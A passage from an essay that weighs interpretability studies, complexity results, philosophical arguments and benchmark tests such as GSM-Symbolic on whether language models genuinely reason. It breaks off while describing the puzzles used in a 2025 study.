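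In a game with five cups, a ball is under one cup, and a text lists a long series of swaps. The ball's position after each swap depends on where it was before. If the model writes down the position each time, every step is easy. In a single forward pass, it has to get through the whole list in a fixed number of layers. It could use fewer layers by combining the swaps in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on, which would take ten rounds for 1,024 swaps. But a longer list needs more rounds, while the number of layers stays the same.

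Writing down intermediate results helps because information inside the network only moves upwards. A result computed in layer 20 can affect higher layers when the model processes later tokens, but it can't go back to layer 1. Once the model writes the result down, the result enters the network again at layer 1, and every layer can use it for the next step.

The theorem's significance depends on TC⁰ being smaller than P, which nearly all complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. The results on what written steps make possible assume an idealised form of attention and a small change to the way each layer scales its input. They show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. The limits on what a transformer can do without written steps concern inputs of unlimited length, so they don't prevent a model with dozens of layers from solving the three-statement office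 puzzle at once. The puzzle belongs to a family, with two claims per clause, that on standard assumptions no fixed transformer can solve at every size without writing intermediate steps. Some transformer can if it writes enough of them. Even with written steps, a transformer probably can't solve general 3-SAT unless the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of *n*.

A network may run out of layers much sooner in practice than the theory requires. Jannik Brinkmann and colleagues trained a six-layer network on the tree problem. According to Maltoni and Ferrara, it climbs one level of the tree per layer, and for deeper trees it follows several stretches of the path in parallel and joins them.

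*Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) examines what happens inside general models while they write out a deduction. The prompts contained facts, rules and worked examples in a compact notation. At each step the model had to choose a premise, decide whether it needed another one and choose a rule. Most other tokens were easy to predict, but at these choices the models often gave the right token a probability below 80%.

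To find attention heads that affect these choices, the researchers patched states from one prompt into another, as Chen and colleagues did. In Llama-3.1-8B, a single head raised the probability of the right rule by more than 30 percentage points on average. They then removed all the heads they had identified, about 3% of the total, from four models. The share of correct steps fell almost to zero, from about 65% in Qwen3-8B and 50% in Llama. Removing 3% of heads at random did much less damage.

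After the removal, the models still produced lines in the right format, but the steps were wrong. On ProntoQA, a test with two possible answers, the model Phi-4 was right 44.6% of the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing. Someone who judged only the style of the text could therefore miss that a model had lost the ability to carry out a deduction. In the intact models, the heads that selected premises and rules affected whether the written steps were right. But the worked examples specified the format and even the search order, and the researchers don't claim that ordinary chains of thought arise the same way.

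### How much a circuit shows

Nguyen and colleagues found that removing all the attention heads in their deduction circuit also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, clearly more than removing random heads did. The heads may therefore do something more general, such as looking up the right item in a long prompt. If so, we would learn less about deduction from the circuit.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a similar problem on a larger scale. They extracted circuits from five models for six tasks, including addition and Boolean logic. When the parts were attention heads and whole MLPs, the circuits were quite stable, since a median of 88.6% of the parts important for one example belonged to the task's common circuit. But removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing other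 tasks' circuits did. When the parts were single neurons, the circuits were specific to their tasks but not stable, and the median share fell to 3.9%.

The circuits found also depended on the method used to find them. Li and Subramani used two methods and measured how much the resulting circuits overlapped, from 0 for no shared parts to 1 for identical circuits. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, while one method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. For Boolean logic, removing the supposed circuit harmed performance little more than removing random parts. Given these results, Chen and colleagues' comparison with random heads doesn't establish whether their specialised heads are specific to logic. The results don't refute their work, though, because they used other models and made claims about stages of processing instead of a fixed set of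 parts.

Circuits with different connections can also work the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had five small models continue repeated sequences, such as "A B C D … A B C", where the next token should be D. They searched for circuits separately with common and rare tokens and found 75 circuits with different connections. But connections found with rare tokens also worked for common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most token groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small networks to use two different procedures, and the tests distinguished them.

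They also found that a popular way of evaluating circuits overstated their accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, because it keeps every outgoing connection of each selected part instead of only the connections the search selected.

These doubts make it risky to say that a model has one circuit for logic, or to infer from different diagrams of two models that they reason differently. In Marr's terms, the diagrams may differ only at the implementation level. The doubts matter less for the experiment with Texas and California, which doesn't assume that the circuit is the only one or that it does nothing else. The researchers correctly predicted how a particular change inside the model would affect its answer.

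A comparison of the three kinds of system has to allow for how much better researchers understand the solver than the other two.

| | Formal solver | Person | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Representation** | Clauses in a logical language, which someone has to supply | Disputed: sentence-like thoughts, imagined possibilities or degrees of belief | Vectors, in which researchers can identify some concepts and values |
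| **Memory** | All the clauses, including learned ones, and a record of current guesses | A few possibilities in working memory, more with pencil and paper | Vectors for each token within a fixed number of layers, and the text written so far |
| **Guarantees** | Sound and complete for propositional logic if the program has no bugs; can supply a certificate | None, though a person can check her work or learn a formal method | None, though a separate program can check a formal proof it writes |
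| **Typical error** | A correct derivation from a wrong translation, or no answer in the available time | Overlooking a possibility, or accepting a conclusion because it is believable | Using a shortcut, choosing the wrong premise or rule, or letting world knowledge interfere |

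## Whether a different mechanism rules out reasoning

The three kinds of system get to Cal by such different routes that many people think the matter is already closed. Their argument, written out in full, goes like this:

1. People reason through some mechanism M.
2. Language models lack M.
3. Whatever reasons does so through M.
4. So language models don't reason.

The conclusion follows from premises 1 and 2 only if premise 3 is added. A quartz watch keeps time without the pendulum that a grandfather clock uses. To conclude that the watch doesn't keep time, someone would have to believe that whatever keeps time uses a pendulum. Similarly, a detailed account of tokens and weights can support premise 2 but not premise 3, which people who argue this way often leave unstated.

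Premise 3 is hard to judge until someone says what M is. M has to be something that reasoning requires, that people share even though they solve puzzles differently, and that models lack. A good test of any candidate for M is to ask which accepted reasoners it would exclude.

### Candidates for M

If M is the activity of nerve cells, premises 1 and 2 are clearly true. Premise 3 excludes no known reasoning animal, but it does exclude imaginary ones. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines that we meet Martians who behave just as people do, and that psychologists later discover their minds work very differently from ours. Block thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to decide that they therefore aren't intelligent. The same goes for Martians without nerve cells. Nerve cells also don't distinguish reasoning from other kinds of thought, since Boghossian's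 depressive uses them when a thought about fun sets off a thought about suffering.

*The Trouble with the Turing Test*, in The New Atlantis, points out that we accept other people as thinking beings on sight because they are human, not because they answer questions well. This fairly describes how we recognise thinkers and explains why we ask for more evidence from a machine than from a stranger. But being human can be a reliable sign of thinking without being part of what thinking is.

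If M is the use of explicit logical rules, the formal solver has M, but many people may not, and apes and lionesses probably don't. Braine and Rips believe that people follow such rules, but Johnson-Laird and Byrne think they imagine possibilities instead, so even premise 1 is in dispute.

If reasoning required conscious thought, the reader who concludes, without noticing, that her roommate has come home would not be reasoning. Millière and Buckner report that many philosophers and cognitive scientists reject very demanding accounts of reasoning because so much reasoning may happen unconsciously or in animals. Someone could reply that an unconscious step counts as reasoning only in a creature that can also reason consciously. The reader would then count as reasoning, but it is unclear why an ability that plays no part in a step should determine whether that step is reasoning.

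In 2024, Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg suggested a more interesting reason to doubt that language models reason. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) describes their view as being that computation only relates inputs to outputs, while people interpret the world through causal theories. Someone who knows what makes an engine start can tell that repainting the car won't help, even if she has never heard of anyone trying it. On this view, a language model has data but no causal theory, so it can confuse cases that look alike but have different causes.

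Reasoning about causes plausibly requires a causal theory, but not all reasoning does. Nobody needs one to conclude that Cal is in the office, and a mathematician who proves a theorem about prime numbers isn't thinking about causes. Felin and Holweg could limit their claim to causal reasoning, but then it would no longer show that models don't reason. Kempt and Lavie also mention an argument by Iris van Rooij and colleagues that recreating human-level cognition on a computer would take impossibly large resources. Even if that is right, a system could reason without being like a human mind.

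Boghossian's taking condition is a better candidate than any of these because it comes with an explanation of why reasoning should require it. It is meant to capture what makes a step the thinker's own and open to criticism. But the condition concerns what a thinker does with her premises, so two very different mechanisms might meet it.

### Reasoning in other forms

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. He noticed that the test might be unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a machine would do badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away. A machine might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and fail the test for that reason. Turing didn't argue that this different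 kind of thinking exists, but he considered the possibility a strong objection to the test. He thought the objection need not worry anyone if a machine did pass.

In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam argued that pain can't be the same thing as one particular state of the human brain, because an octopus can presumably feel pain although its nervous system is very unlike ours. He proposed that a state is pain because of its role, which includes what causes it and what it leads to. The idea that the same kind of mental state can occur in physically different systems is called multiple realizability. If it applies to reasoning, the fact that a language model runs on silicon doesn't prevent it from reasoning.

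Putnam's argument may not extend to language models. If the role of reasoning includes every step between premises and conclusion, only a system that takes the same steps as people can fill it. The argument would then cover only differences at Marr's implementation level, which concerns the physical system that carries out the steps. Language models also differ from people at the algorithmic level, which concerns the steps themselves. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without carrying a 1.

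Block's Martians differ from us in procedure. He compares the two species to machines whose engineers made different choices. One machine might store information in English and apply rules of inference directly to English sentences. Another might first translate each sentence into an artificial language that displays its logical form, which takes extra computation but makes the rules simpler. It is hard to believe that only one of these machines could draw inferences. Ford's experiments support the same point in humans, since the people who drew circles and the people who substituted terms were all reasoning.

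### Simulated reasoning

Kempt and Lavie argue that language models already reason in their own way. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and they think it can be purely a matter of behaviour. Reasoning models imitate a person thinking through a problem aloud. Because the models use their own text to make progress on the problem, the imitation does for them what thinking aloud does for a person. People also learn to reason partly by copying others, and they use many shortcuts whose principles they don't grasp. Kempt and Lavie add that comparing models with Aristotle, Newton or the mathematician Terence Tao is unfair, because most people rarely reason at that level.

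However, they regard simulated reasoning as only one part of human reasoning. They also consider it brittle, because an early mistake carries through to the answer and models lack the common sense to catch it.

The philosopher John Searle held that simulating something doesn't produce it, just as a computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anyone wet. In his best-known thought experiment, from 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for answering Chinese questions with Chinese symbols. His answers are good, but he doesn't understand them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

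A simulation of addition, however, does add. If a program simulates a child working out 36 + 59 and arrives at 95, anyone who needed the sum now has it. A storm consists of wind and water, which a computer simulating one doesn't contain. A sum is a relation between numbers, and is the same whether a child or a program works it out. Reasoning is like addition if it consists of getting from premises to what they support, by steps that depend on the premises. It is more like a storm if it requires understanding what the premises mean. Searle would say that even a calculator's symbols stand for numbers only because people interpret them that way.

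Philosophers disagree about whether anything inside a language model has a meaning of its own. Millière and Buckner describe the objection that training a model to predict text gives its internal states only the function of tracking words. Mollo and Millière answer that later training on human preferences also rewards factual accuracy, so it favours states that track the world. If they are right, Searle's objection is much weaker against models trained this way, though it could still apply to conscious understanding.

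What a program simulates also matters. Block describes a computer that calculates the path of every particle in your body and therefore types whatever you would type. He thinks it is only computing trajectories when you would be doing philosophy. At the other extreme, a program can simulate just the look of an argument. Nguyen and colleagues' models did this when they wrote wrong steps in the right format after losing attention heads. Kempt and Lavie's claim is most convincing for simulations in which each step depends on the earlier ones as it would for a person.

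### A machine that looks everything up

Kempt and Lavie's definition requires a system to use its own intellectual capacity, which behaviour alone can't establish. In one of Block's examples, a man called Jones plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by repeating each one's moves against the other. Once we know this, his games are no evidence of his intelligence.

Block's main example is a machine that does the same with conversation. Its programmers list every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one side's lines all make sense. To keep that side consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After the judge replies, it looks for a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine would pass an hour-long Turing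 test, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking.

The list would be absurdly long. Block starts from an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words and supposes, admittedly arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, the number of possible conversations is

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

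The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Drew McDermott, who made fun of "UNDERSTAND" in 1976, later did a more careful calculation. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, allows the judge 500 characters per turn and a vocabulary of 10,000 common words, with a few invented words and punctuation marks. This gives roughly 10³⁶⁷ possible messages. The machine needs only one reply to each, so 50 exchanges require about

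(10³⁶⁷)⁵⁰ = 10¹⁸³⁵⁰

entries. (McDermott gives 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, a slip that doesn't affect his argument.) Even if the judge could choose from only ten messages each time, 50 exchanges would need 10⁵⁰ entries, about as many as there are atoms in the Earth.

Block's argument doesn't depend on whether anyone could build the machine. He is arguing against the claim that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says, and a claim about what intelligence is has to hold in every possible case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, the example is often described as a knockdown objection to purely behavioural standards. It shows that we can't always tell from a system's behaviour whether it is intelligent, however much of that behaviour we see.

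This doesn't support premise 3, because Block excludes one kind of process without requiring all intelligent systems to share another. He can therefore deny that the machine is intelligent while accepting that the Martians are. He suggests that the machine lacks a "richness" of processing that may involve applying general principles of learning and problem solving, but he admits that he can't be more specific.

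*Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes his conclusion, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, explains why it isn't intelligent. McDermott objects that the table need not come from programmers who thought of every reply. If cognitive scientists wrote a program that accurately modelled Aunt Bertha's mind, another program could convert it into a table automatically. McDermott thinks we should then credit the table with any mental states we credited to the original program. He adds that a computer running for a limited time can pass through only a limited number of states, so a huge state diagram could describe an intelligent program too.

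McDermott is right that calling something a table doesn't settle whether it is intelligent, but converting a program into a table could remove what made the program intelligent. In a program that reasons about the office puzzle, the step that rules out Ann may also help solve thousands of other puzzles, and changing it would change all those answers. In Block's table, every reply is a separate entry, so changing the answer to the office puzzle from "Cal" to "Bob" would not affect the answer to the same puzzle about valves. McDermott could reply that a machine with the same diagram of states might be built from parts that share their work. Such a machine might be possible, but it would no longer simply look up its answers.

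Language models are not lookup tables in Block's sense. Millière and Buckner note that these models memorise some of their training text word for word, but that their capacity to do so is limited and they produce text that isn't in the training data. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights has 1.6 × 10¹³ bits of storage, far too little to hold Block's list. A model could still have memorised the answer to a particular well-known puzzle.

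### The Markov-kernel argument

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, doubts that models reason because of what they compute. He describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a function that takes the present state of a process and gives the probabilities of what comes next:

κ: X → Δ(V), where κ(y | x) = P(next token is y, given the text x)

X is the set of all texts of up to L tokens, the most the model can take in at once. Δ(V) is the set of all probability distributions over the vocabulary V. The process is "memoryless" in the sense that the next token depends only on the text now in the window, regardless of how that text was produced. If "sat" is the most probable word after "The cat" and the software always picks the most probable word, then starting from "The cat" produces the same text as starting from "The cat sat".

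Common definitions describe reasoning as thinking about something logically and systematically. Højer argues that training does not make a model do this, because it fits the kernel to the statistics of a body of text and does not force the model to treat logically equivalent texts alike. In his view, output that looks logical reflects patterns in the data, so he would call what models do "inference" in the statistician's sense. He uses the kernel to illustrate this view, not to prove it.

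He also proposes two ways to measure how close a model comes to being logical. The first concerns changes that make no logical difference, such as writing "Cal or Ann" for "Ann or Cal". If t is such a change and D is the distance between two sets of probabilities, then

D(κ(· | x), κ(· | t(x))) ≤ ε for every text x and every such change t

The distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in each answer's probability. If a model gives "Cal" 90% and "Ann" 10% in the original puzzle, but 70% and 30% after the change, the distance is ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2, so ε must be at least 0.2.

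The other measure concerns a rule of inference such as modus ponens:

κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ whenever the rule leads from x to y

If the model always gives the right conclusion a probability of at least 70%, δ is 0.3. For a perfectly logical system, ε and δ would both be zero. Both measures depend on the worst case, so a single bad answer among millions can make them large.

A formal solver fits the same description. It could read a puzzle as text, print its answer one character at a time, and work everything out again from the text so far before printing each character. For every text up to a certain length, such a solver gives one character a probability of 1 and all the others 0, so it is a Markov kernel. The computer's memory also forms a Markov chain, because m bits can be in at most 2^m states and each state determines the next. If being a Markov kernel ruled out reasoning, it would rule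 out reasoning by the solver, which is fully logical and systematic.

The formula can't distinguish a solver from a lookup table either. A table with the right entries would give every text the same probabilities as the solver, so it would have the same kernel. The kernel completely describes how a system responds to text, but Block's machine shows that such a description can leave open whether the system is intelligent.

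Højer is right, though, that a language model has no guarantee of consistency. A proof about the solver's rules shows that ε and δ are zero for every puzzle that fits in its memory, as long as the program has no bugs. Nobody has such a proof for a general language model. Researchers can test many cases, but the worst result they find is only a lower bound on the worst case, because untested cases may be worse.

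People have no guarantee either. In their first experiment, Evans and colleagues found that people accepted valid arguments 92% of the time when the conclusion was believable and 46% of the time when it wasn't. A single system with those rates would have an ε of at least 0.46. The rates are group averages and don't measure any one person, but they make it hard to insist that a reasoner must have an ε near zero. The missing guarantee is a good reason to have a checker verify a model's proof, but not to deny that the model reasoned.

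### A stochastic core

*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument about abduction, reasoning from an observation to a possible explanation. Someone who comes home to a wet lawn may suppose that it has rained, though a sprinkler would explain it too. Language models often seem to do this well. In one of the paper's examples, Alice finds Bob unconscious next to a spilt cup of coffee. A model's answer might be that he either slipped on the coffee or fainted and dropped the cup, and that slipping seems more plausible.

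Floridi and colleagues argue that the model's output only looks like abduction. In their view, the model is stochastic at its core because it learns correlations from text and picks words according to probabilities. Its output resembles abduction because the training text contains people's explanations. The model doesn't check its own explanations against the world, and it tends to offer one even when the evidence supports none.

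Randomness can't disqualify a model from reasoning. The software can always choose the most probable token, which removes chance from the model's answers, and a solver can guess at random and still be sound. Floridi and colleagues reply that even a model that always chooses the most probable token encodes frequencies it learned from a random starting point. But knowing how a system acquired a procedure doesn't tell us what the procedure is.

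Their more important claim is that the model moves from words to words by learned association. Some evidence counts against this. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal diagnosis of the pregnant patient, its suggestion changed to fit a different diagnosis, so a diagnosis that appeared nowhere in the text had affected its answer. This doesn't show that the model weighed the two diagnoses against each other, and the link from symptoms to diagnosis could itself be a learned association.

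The lack of checking is a serious weakness in practice, but it doesn't rule out reasoning. Floridi and colleagues themselves mention the traditional distinction between discovering a hypothesis and justifying it. A detective who thinks of an explanation in her armchair has already reasoned, even if she still needs to look for evidence.

Floridi and colleagues also contrast a person who sees smoke and infers a real fire with a model that predicts the word "fire". If the model's states are only about words, the difference is deep, but this is again the dispute about meaning and has little to do with probability. They say that reasoning models also produce their hidden chains of thought by completing tokens, and that adding an "abduction engine" would only confirm that current models lack one. They overlook the possibility that training could produce such a mechanism inside the network.

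Both papers come close to the redescription fallacy of treating a model's training objective as a full account of what it does. Højer writes that a language model is still optimised to give the most likely next token, however much attention and chains of thought add. That is true of pretraining, but the objective specifies only what the training rewarded, and many different procedures could have earned the reward. Similarly, natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, but some of those animals can count or recognise faces.

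Avoiding the fallacy leaves open whether models reason, and we have to examine trained models to find out. Some conclusions do follow from a model's design alone, such as Merrill and Sabharwal's limits on what a transformer can compute without writing intermediate steps. Impressive behaviour can also have an ordinary explanation in the training data. Millière and Buckner point out that a model's plausible chess moves are less surprising if it trained on thousands of recorded games.

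### Which differences would settle it

Some differences between models and people would show that a model doesn't reason, while others are relevant only to how it reasons or how far to trust it.

| Suppose that a language model… | Does it follow that it doesn't reason? |
|---|---|
| runs on chips instead of nerve cells | No |
| uses a procedure that people don't use | No, if its steps still lead from the premises to what they support |
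| learned by predicting text | No, because many procedures could have come out of that training |
| picks tokens at random or has no guarantee of consistency | No, though its answers need more checking |
| retrieves a stored answer without using the premises | Yes, for that answer |
| would give the same answer if someone removed a premise the answer depends on | Yes, for that answer, unless it has other grounds |
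| can't take premises to support a conclusion | Yes on Boghossian's account, no on Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's or Buckner's |
| has no beliefs or intentions | Yes if reasoning is a change in them, as Harman held; no if deriving consequences is enough |

The last row is difficult to apply because researchers have no reliable way to detect beliefs in a model. Millière and Buckner describe four conditions that Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein set for an internal state to resemble a belief. The state should track the truth, be consistent with the model's other states, be readable by the same method across different subjects, and affect what the model writes. Current methods don't meet this standard. Levinstein and Herrmann trained small programs to tell from a model's internal states whether a statement was true, but the programs did worse than chance on negations of the same statements.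 They had probably detected something other than truth that correlates with it in simple positive sentences. The model may have had no beliefs, or the programs may have missed them.

The rows about stored answers and removed premises are easier to test, but they apply to one answer at a time. Claude 3.5 Haiku reached "Austin" partly through the intermediate step "Texas" and partly through a shortcut. A model could work out the answer to an unfamiliar version of the office puzzle but retrieve a stored answer to a famous one.

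## Association or inference: tests on altered problems

Some philosophers think that language models differ from people in kind, because models either don't think at all or only associate one thing with another. If they are right, a model that names Cal hasn't inferred that he is in the office, even if it solves every such puzzle. Computer scientists have looked for evidence by altering problems that models can solve and checking whether the answers change as they should.

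### The argument from rationality

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue like this:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. So ChatGPT doesn't think.

The argument is valid. It has the same form as the office puzzle's step from the two conditionals about Ann to the conclusion that she is out. Premise 1 is the old philosophical idea that thinkers are rational by nature. Premise 2 rests on the claim that ChatGPT doesn't respond correctly to its evidence.

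As Gottlieb and colleagues explain the argument, a thinker is rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference is correct if its premises entail or support its conclusion. Stoljar and Zhang hold that a model's premises could only be about patterns in English text. Suppose a model believes that the word "wet" often appears near the word "rain". That is not evidence that any street is wet, so a model that concluded something about a street would be confusing words with what they stand for. If its conclusions were also about words, they could follow from its premises, but the model would be reasoning only about words.

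Premise 2 therefore depends on whether anything inside a model represents the world, which is still disputed. If later training gives a model states that track real streets, as Mollo and Millière think it can, the model's evidence and conclusions could be about the same thing.

Gottlieb and colleagues argue against premise 1. Stoljar and Zhang defend it by imagining a creature none of whose beliefs ever supports another. They say it would be better to deny that this creature thinks than to call it so badly irrational. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that being irrational, in this sense, consists of making incorrect inferences, which are still inferences and therefore a kind of thinking. A teacher who finds a bad step in a student's homework doesn't conclude that the student took no step. A mind could also have a bad rule built in, such as the fallacious step from wet streets back to rain.

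This is a good reply about any single inference, but the teacher can recognise the bad step because the rest of the homework makes sense. We would have no such reason to say that a creature that never made sense had beliefs, so Stoljar and Zhang may be right about their extreme case. It is far from obvious that ChatGPT is such a case, since most of its answers to simple questions fit the evidence in the question. Stoljar and Zhang can count it as one only if its premises are just about words.

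### Can reasons change the step?

Gottlieb and colleagues argue that if a language model thinks at all, it probably only associates ideas rather than making inferences. They assume, for the sake of argument, that models have mental states that represent the world, and ask how one such state leads to another. They count association as thinking. For example, the word "unscrupulous" may make you think of lawyers, even though you haven't drawn any conclusion about them.

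They base their claim on how people can change what a system does, not just on the fact that a neural network consists of weighted connections, since such a network could in principle carry out rules. They illustrate this with an example from Eric Mandelbaum. Someone eats lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, and vomits, and from then on its smell makes her feel sick. She later learns that the cause was poison on the fish, not the lutefisk itself, but the smell still makes her feel sick. Extinction, in which she smells lutefisk many times without falling ill, would help, as would counterconditioning, in which she comes to link the smell with something pleasant. By contrast, if you infer from the sound of the door that your roommate is home, you will drop that belief as soon as you learn that he is abroad.

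So if extinction or counterconditioning can directly change a transition between two mental states, and giving reasons can't, the transition is probably associative. The word "directly" excludes methods such as brain surgery, which could disrupt an inference as easily as an association. Gottlieb and colleagues then go through the ways of changing what a trained model does.

| Method | Example | Their verdict |
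|---|---|---|
| More pretraining | A model trained only on "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" continues "sleep" with "furiously". After training on Wikipedia, it prefers "peacefully". | Extinction |
| Training on human ratings | A model stops replying "that's a stupid question" because raters give this a low score. | Counterconditioning |
| Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of tokens more random | A model gives more varied answers to "Where is Paris?" | Not direct, like putting an electrode in someone's brain |
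| Changing the prompt | A model sees that y is 3, 5 and 7 when x is 1, 2 and 3, and answers 9 for x = 4. | Neither extinction nor counterconditioning, but not giving reasons either |

The last row matters most. If someone changes "Ann or Cal is in the office" to "Ann or Dora is in the office", a good model will answer "Dora" instead of "Cal". Gottlieb and colleagues grant that picking up a pattern from a prompt looks like learning and not much like association, but they deny that a model passes their test that way.

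Gottlieb and colleagues' main argument is that a reason can only move a thinker who believes it. They hold that a model's beliefs, if it has any, depend on its weights, which don't change during a conversation. On this view, the model can't come to believe what the prompt says, so the prompt can't give it a reason that moves it. They also consider a weaker requirement, that the prompt only has to redirect the model's attention rationally. According to the philosopher Susanna Siegel, attention is rational or irrational only if a conclusion controls it, as when a prejudiced conclusion makes an employer look for faults in some CVs and not in others. To apply this to a model, we would already have to know that it draws conclusions. Gottlieb and colleagues therefore think changing the prompt gives us, at best, no evidence either way.

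The main argument relies on too strict a standard for belief. Gottlieb and colleagues count passing judgements as thoughts, alongside lasting beliefs. Someone doing the office puzzle keeps its three statements in mind for a minute and then forgets them. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting new memories of facts or events, but he could still follow a conversation and respond to what he had just heard. The vectors a model computes from a prompt could play a similar role. They last as long as the conversation, and Lindsey and colleagues changed a model's answer from Austin to Sacramento by altering some of them. If a passing state can be a reason, then a model's fixed weights don't prevent it from having reasons.

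The training method also doesn't show what kind of process it changes. Gottlieb and colleagues cite evidence that transformers don't handle variables as a rule-based system would. But the small network that Wu, Geiger and Millière trained learned to follow chains of variables through the same kind of gradual weight adjustment that Gottlieb and colleagues describe as extinction.

Still, they are right that a changed answer isn't enough to show inference. A dog may salivate at a bell and cower at a whistle, and association can explain both responses. Replacing Cal with Dora changes the premises without testing the step from them to the conclusion. A better test keeps the premises and adds a reason not to rely on one of them, such as "Whoever said that Ann or Cal is in was looking at last week's calendar." Anyone who had inferred that Cal is in should now leave the question open. A model that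 did the same would be responding to a reason, which the nausea doesn't do. But it might have learned this response from the many texts in which a correction follows a claim, so the best tests use alterations that the training text is unlikely to contain.

### School problems with new numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, altered problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of more than 8,000 grade-school arithmetic questions. Models might have seen the answers in training because the questions were so widely available. The researchers turned 100 test questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. A new version needs the same steps as the original, so a system with a general method should do equally well on both. They also wrote versions with extra conditions or with a remark that sounds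 relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the 25 models they tested.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
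| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

New names and numbers made only a modest difference. Most models did somewhat better on the original questions, which would make sense if some of those questions had been in their training data. New numbers lowered scores more than new names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the drops aren't statistically significant under assumptions that Desi Ivanova and colleagues prefer.

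They put more weight on how much the scores varied between the 50 sets of altered questions. For Phi-3.5-mini, the best and worst sets were about 15 percentage points apart. But each set had only 100 questions, and the model's average was 82.1%. If its mistakes fell on questions at random, its scores would have a standard deviation of

√(0.821 × 0.179 / 100) ≈ 3.8 percentage points

The actual figure was 3.4. A formal solver's results wouldn't vary at all, so the model has no perfect procedure. But the variation is no larger than we would expect from any system that gets 18% of its answers wrong. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested no pupils, but they write that the results of a pupil who understood the mathematics wouldn't vary so much when only the names change.

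The extra conditions had a larger effect. In one question, a 60-minute call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. In a harder version, the price falls again to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, and bills above $10 get a 25% discount, so the call costs $18. Accuracy fell faster as the researchers added conditions, which they interpret as a sign of pattern matching. But any fallible reasoner has more chances to make a mistake in a longer problem, as Rips's theory predicts for people. The accuracy of one model, o1-preview, also didn't fall.

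In a more revealing experiment, the researchers trained Phi-3.5 on another 10,000 problems with one extra condition. It became slightly better at new problems with one extra condition but worse at problems with two. If it had learned how to handle an extra condition, it should have been able to handle two.

The irrelevant remarks caused the most trouble. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. In another, a shopper asks what to pay now and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, and o1-preview wrongly took off 10%. Some models did no better when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question without the remark, but some weaker models improved a lot.

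This looks like association, because in school problems a number near the word "smaller" often has to be subtracted. At least in these cases, the models didn't base their answers on what the text supports. Children do this too. In a well-known French study from around 1980, researchers told pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. Most pupils gave a number, because they had learned that every number in a school problem is there for a reason. Many of them clearly weren't reasoning about the captain's age, but nobody concluded that children never reason.

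Some of the remarks are also debatable. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The models left out the donated items, and a careful reader might wonder whether to do the same.

### Longer and longer puzzles

In 2025 several of the same researchers tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make harder step by step (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, *The Illusion of Thinking*). The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves and ten need 1,023. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their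 own agent is there. The other two puzzles involve swapping the positions of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

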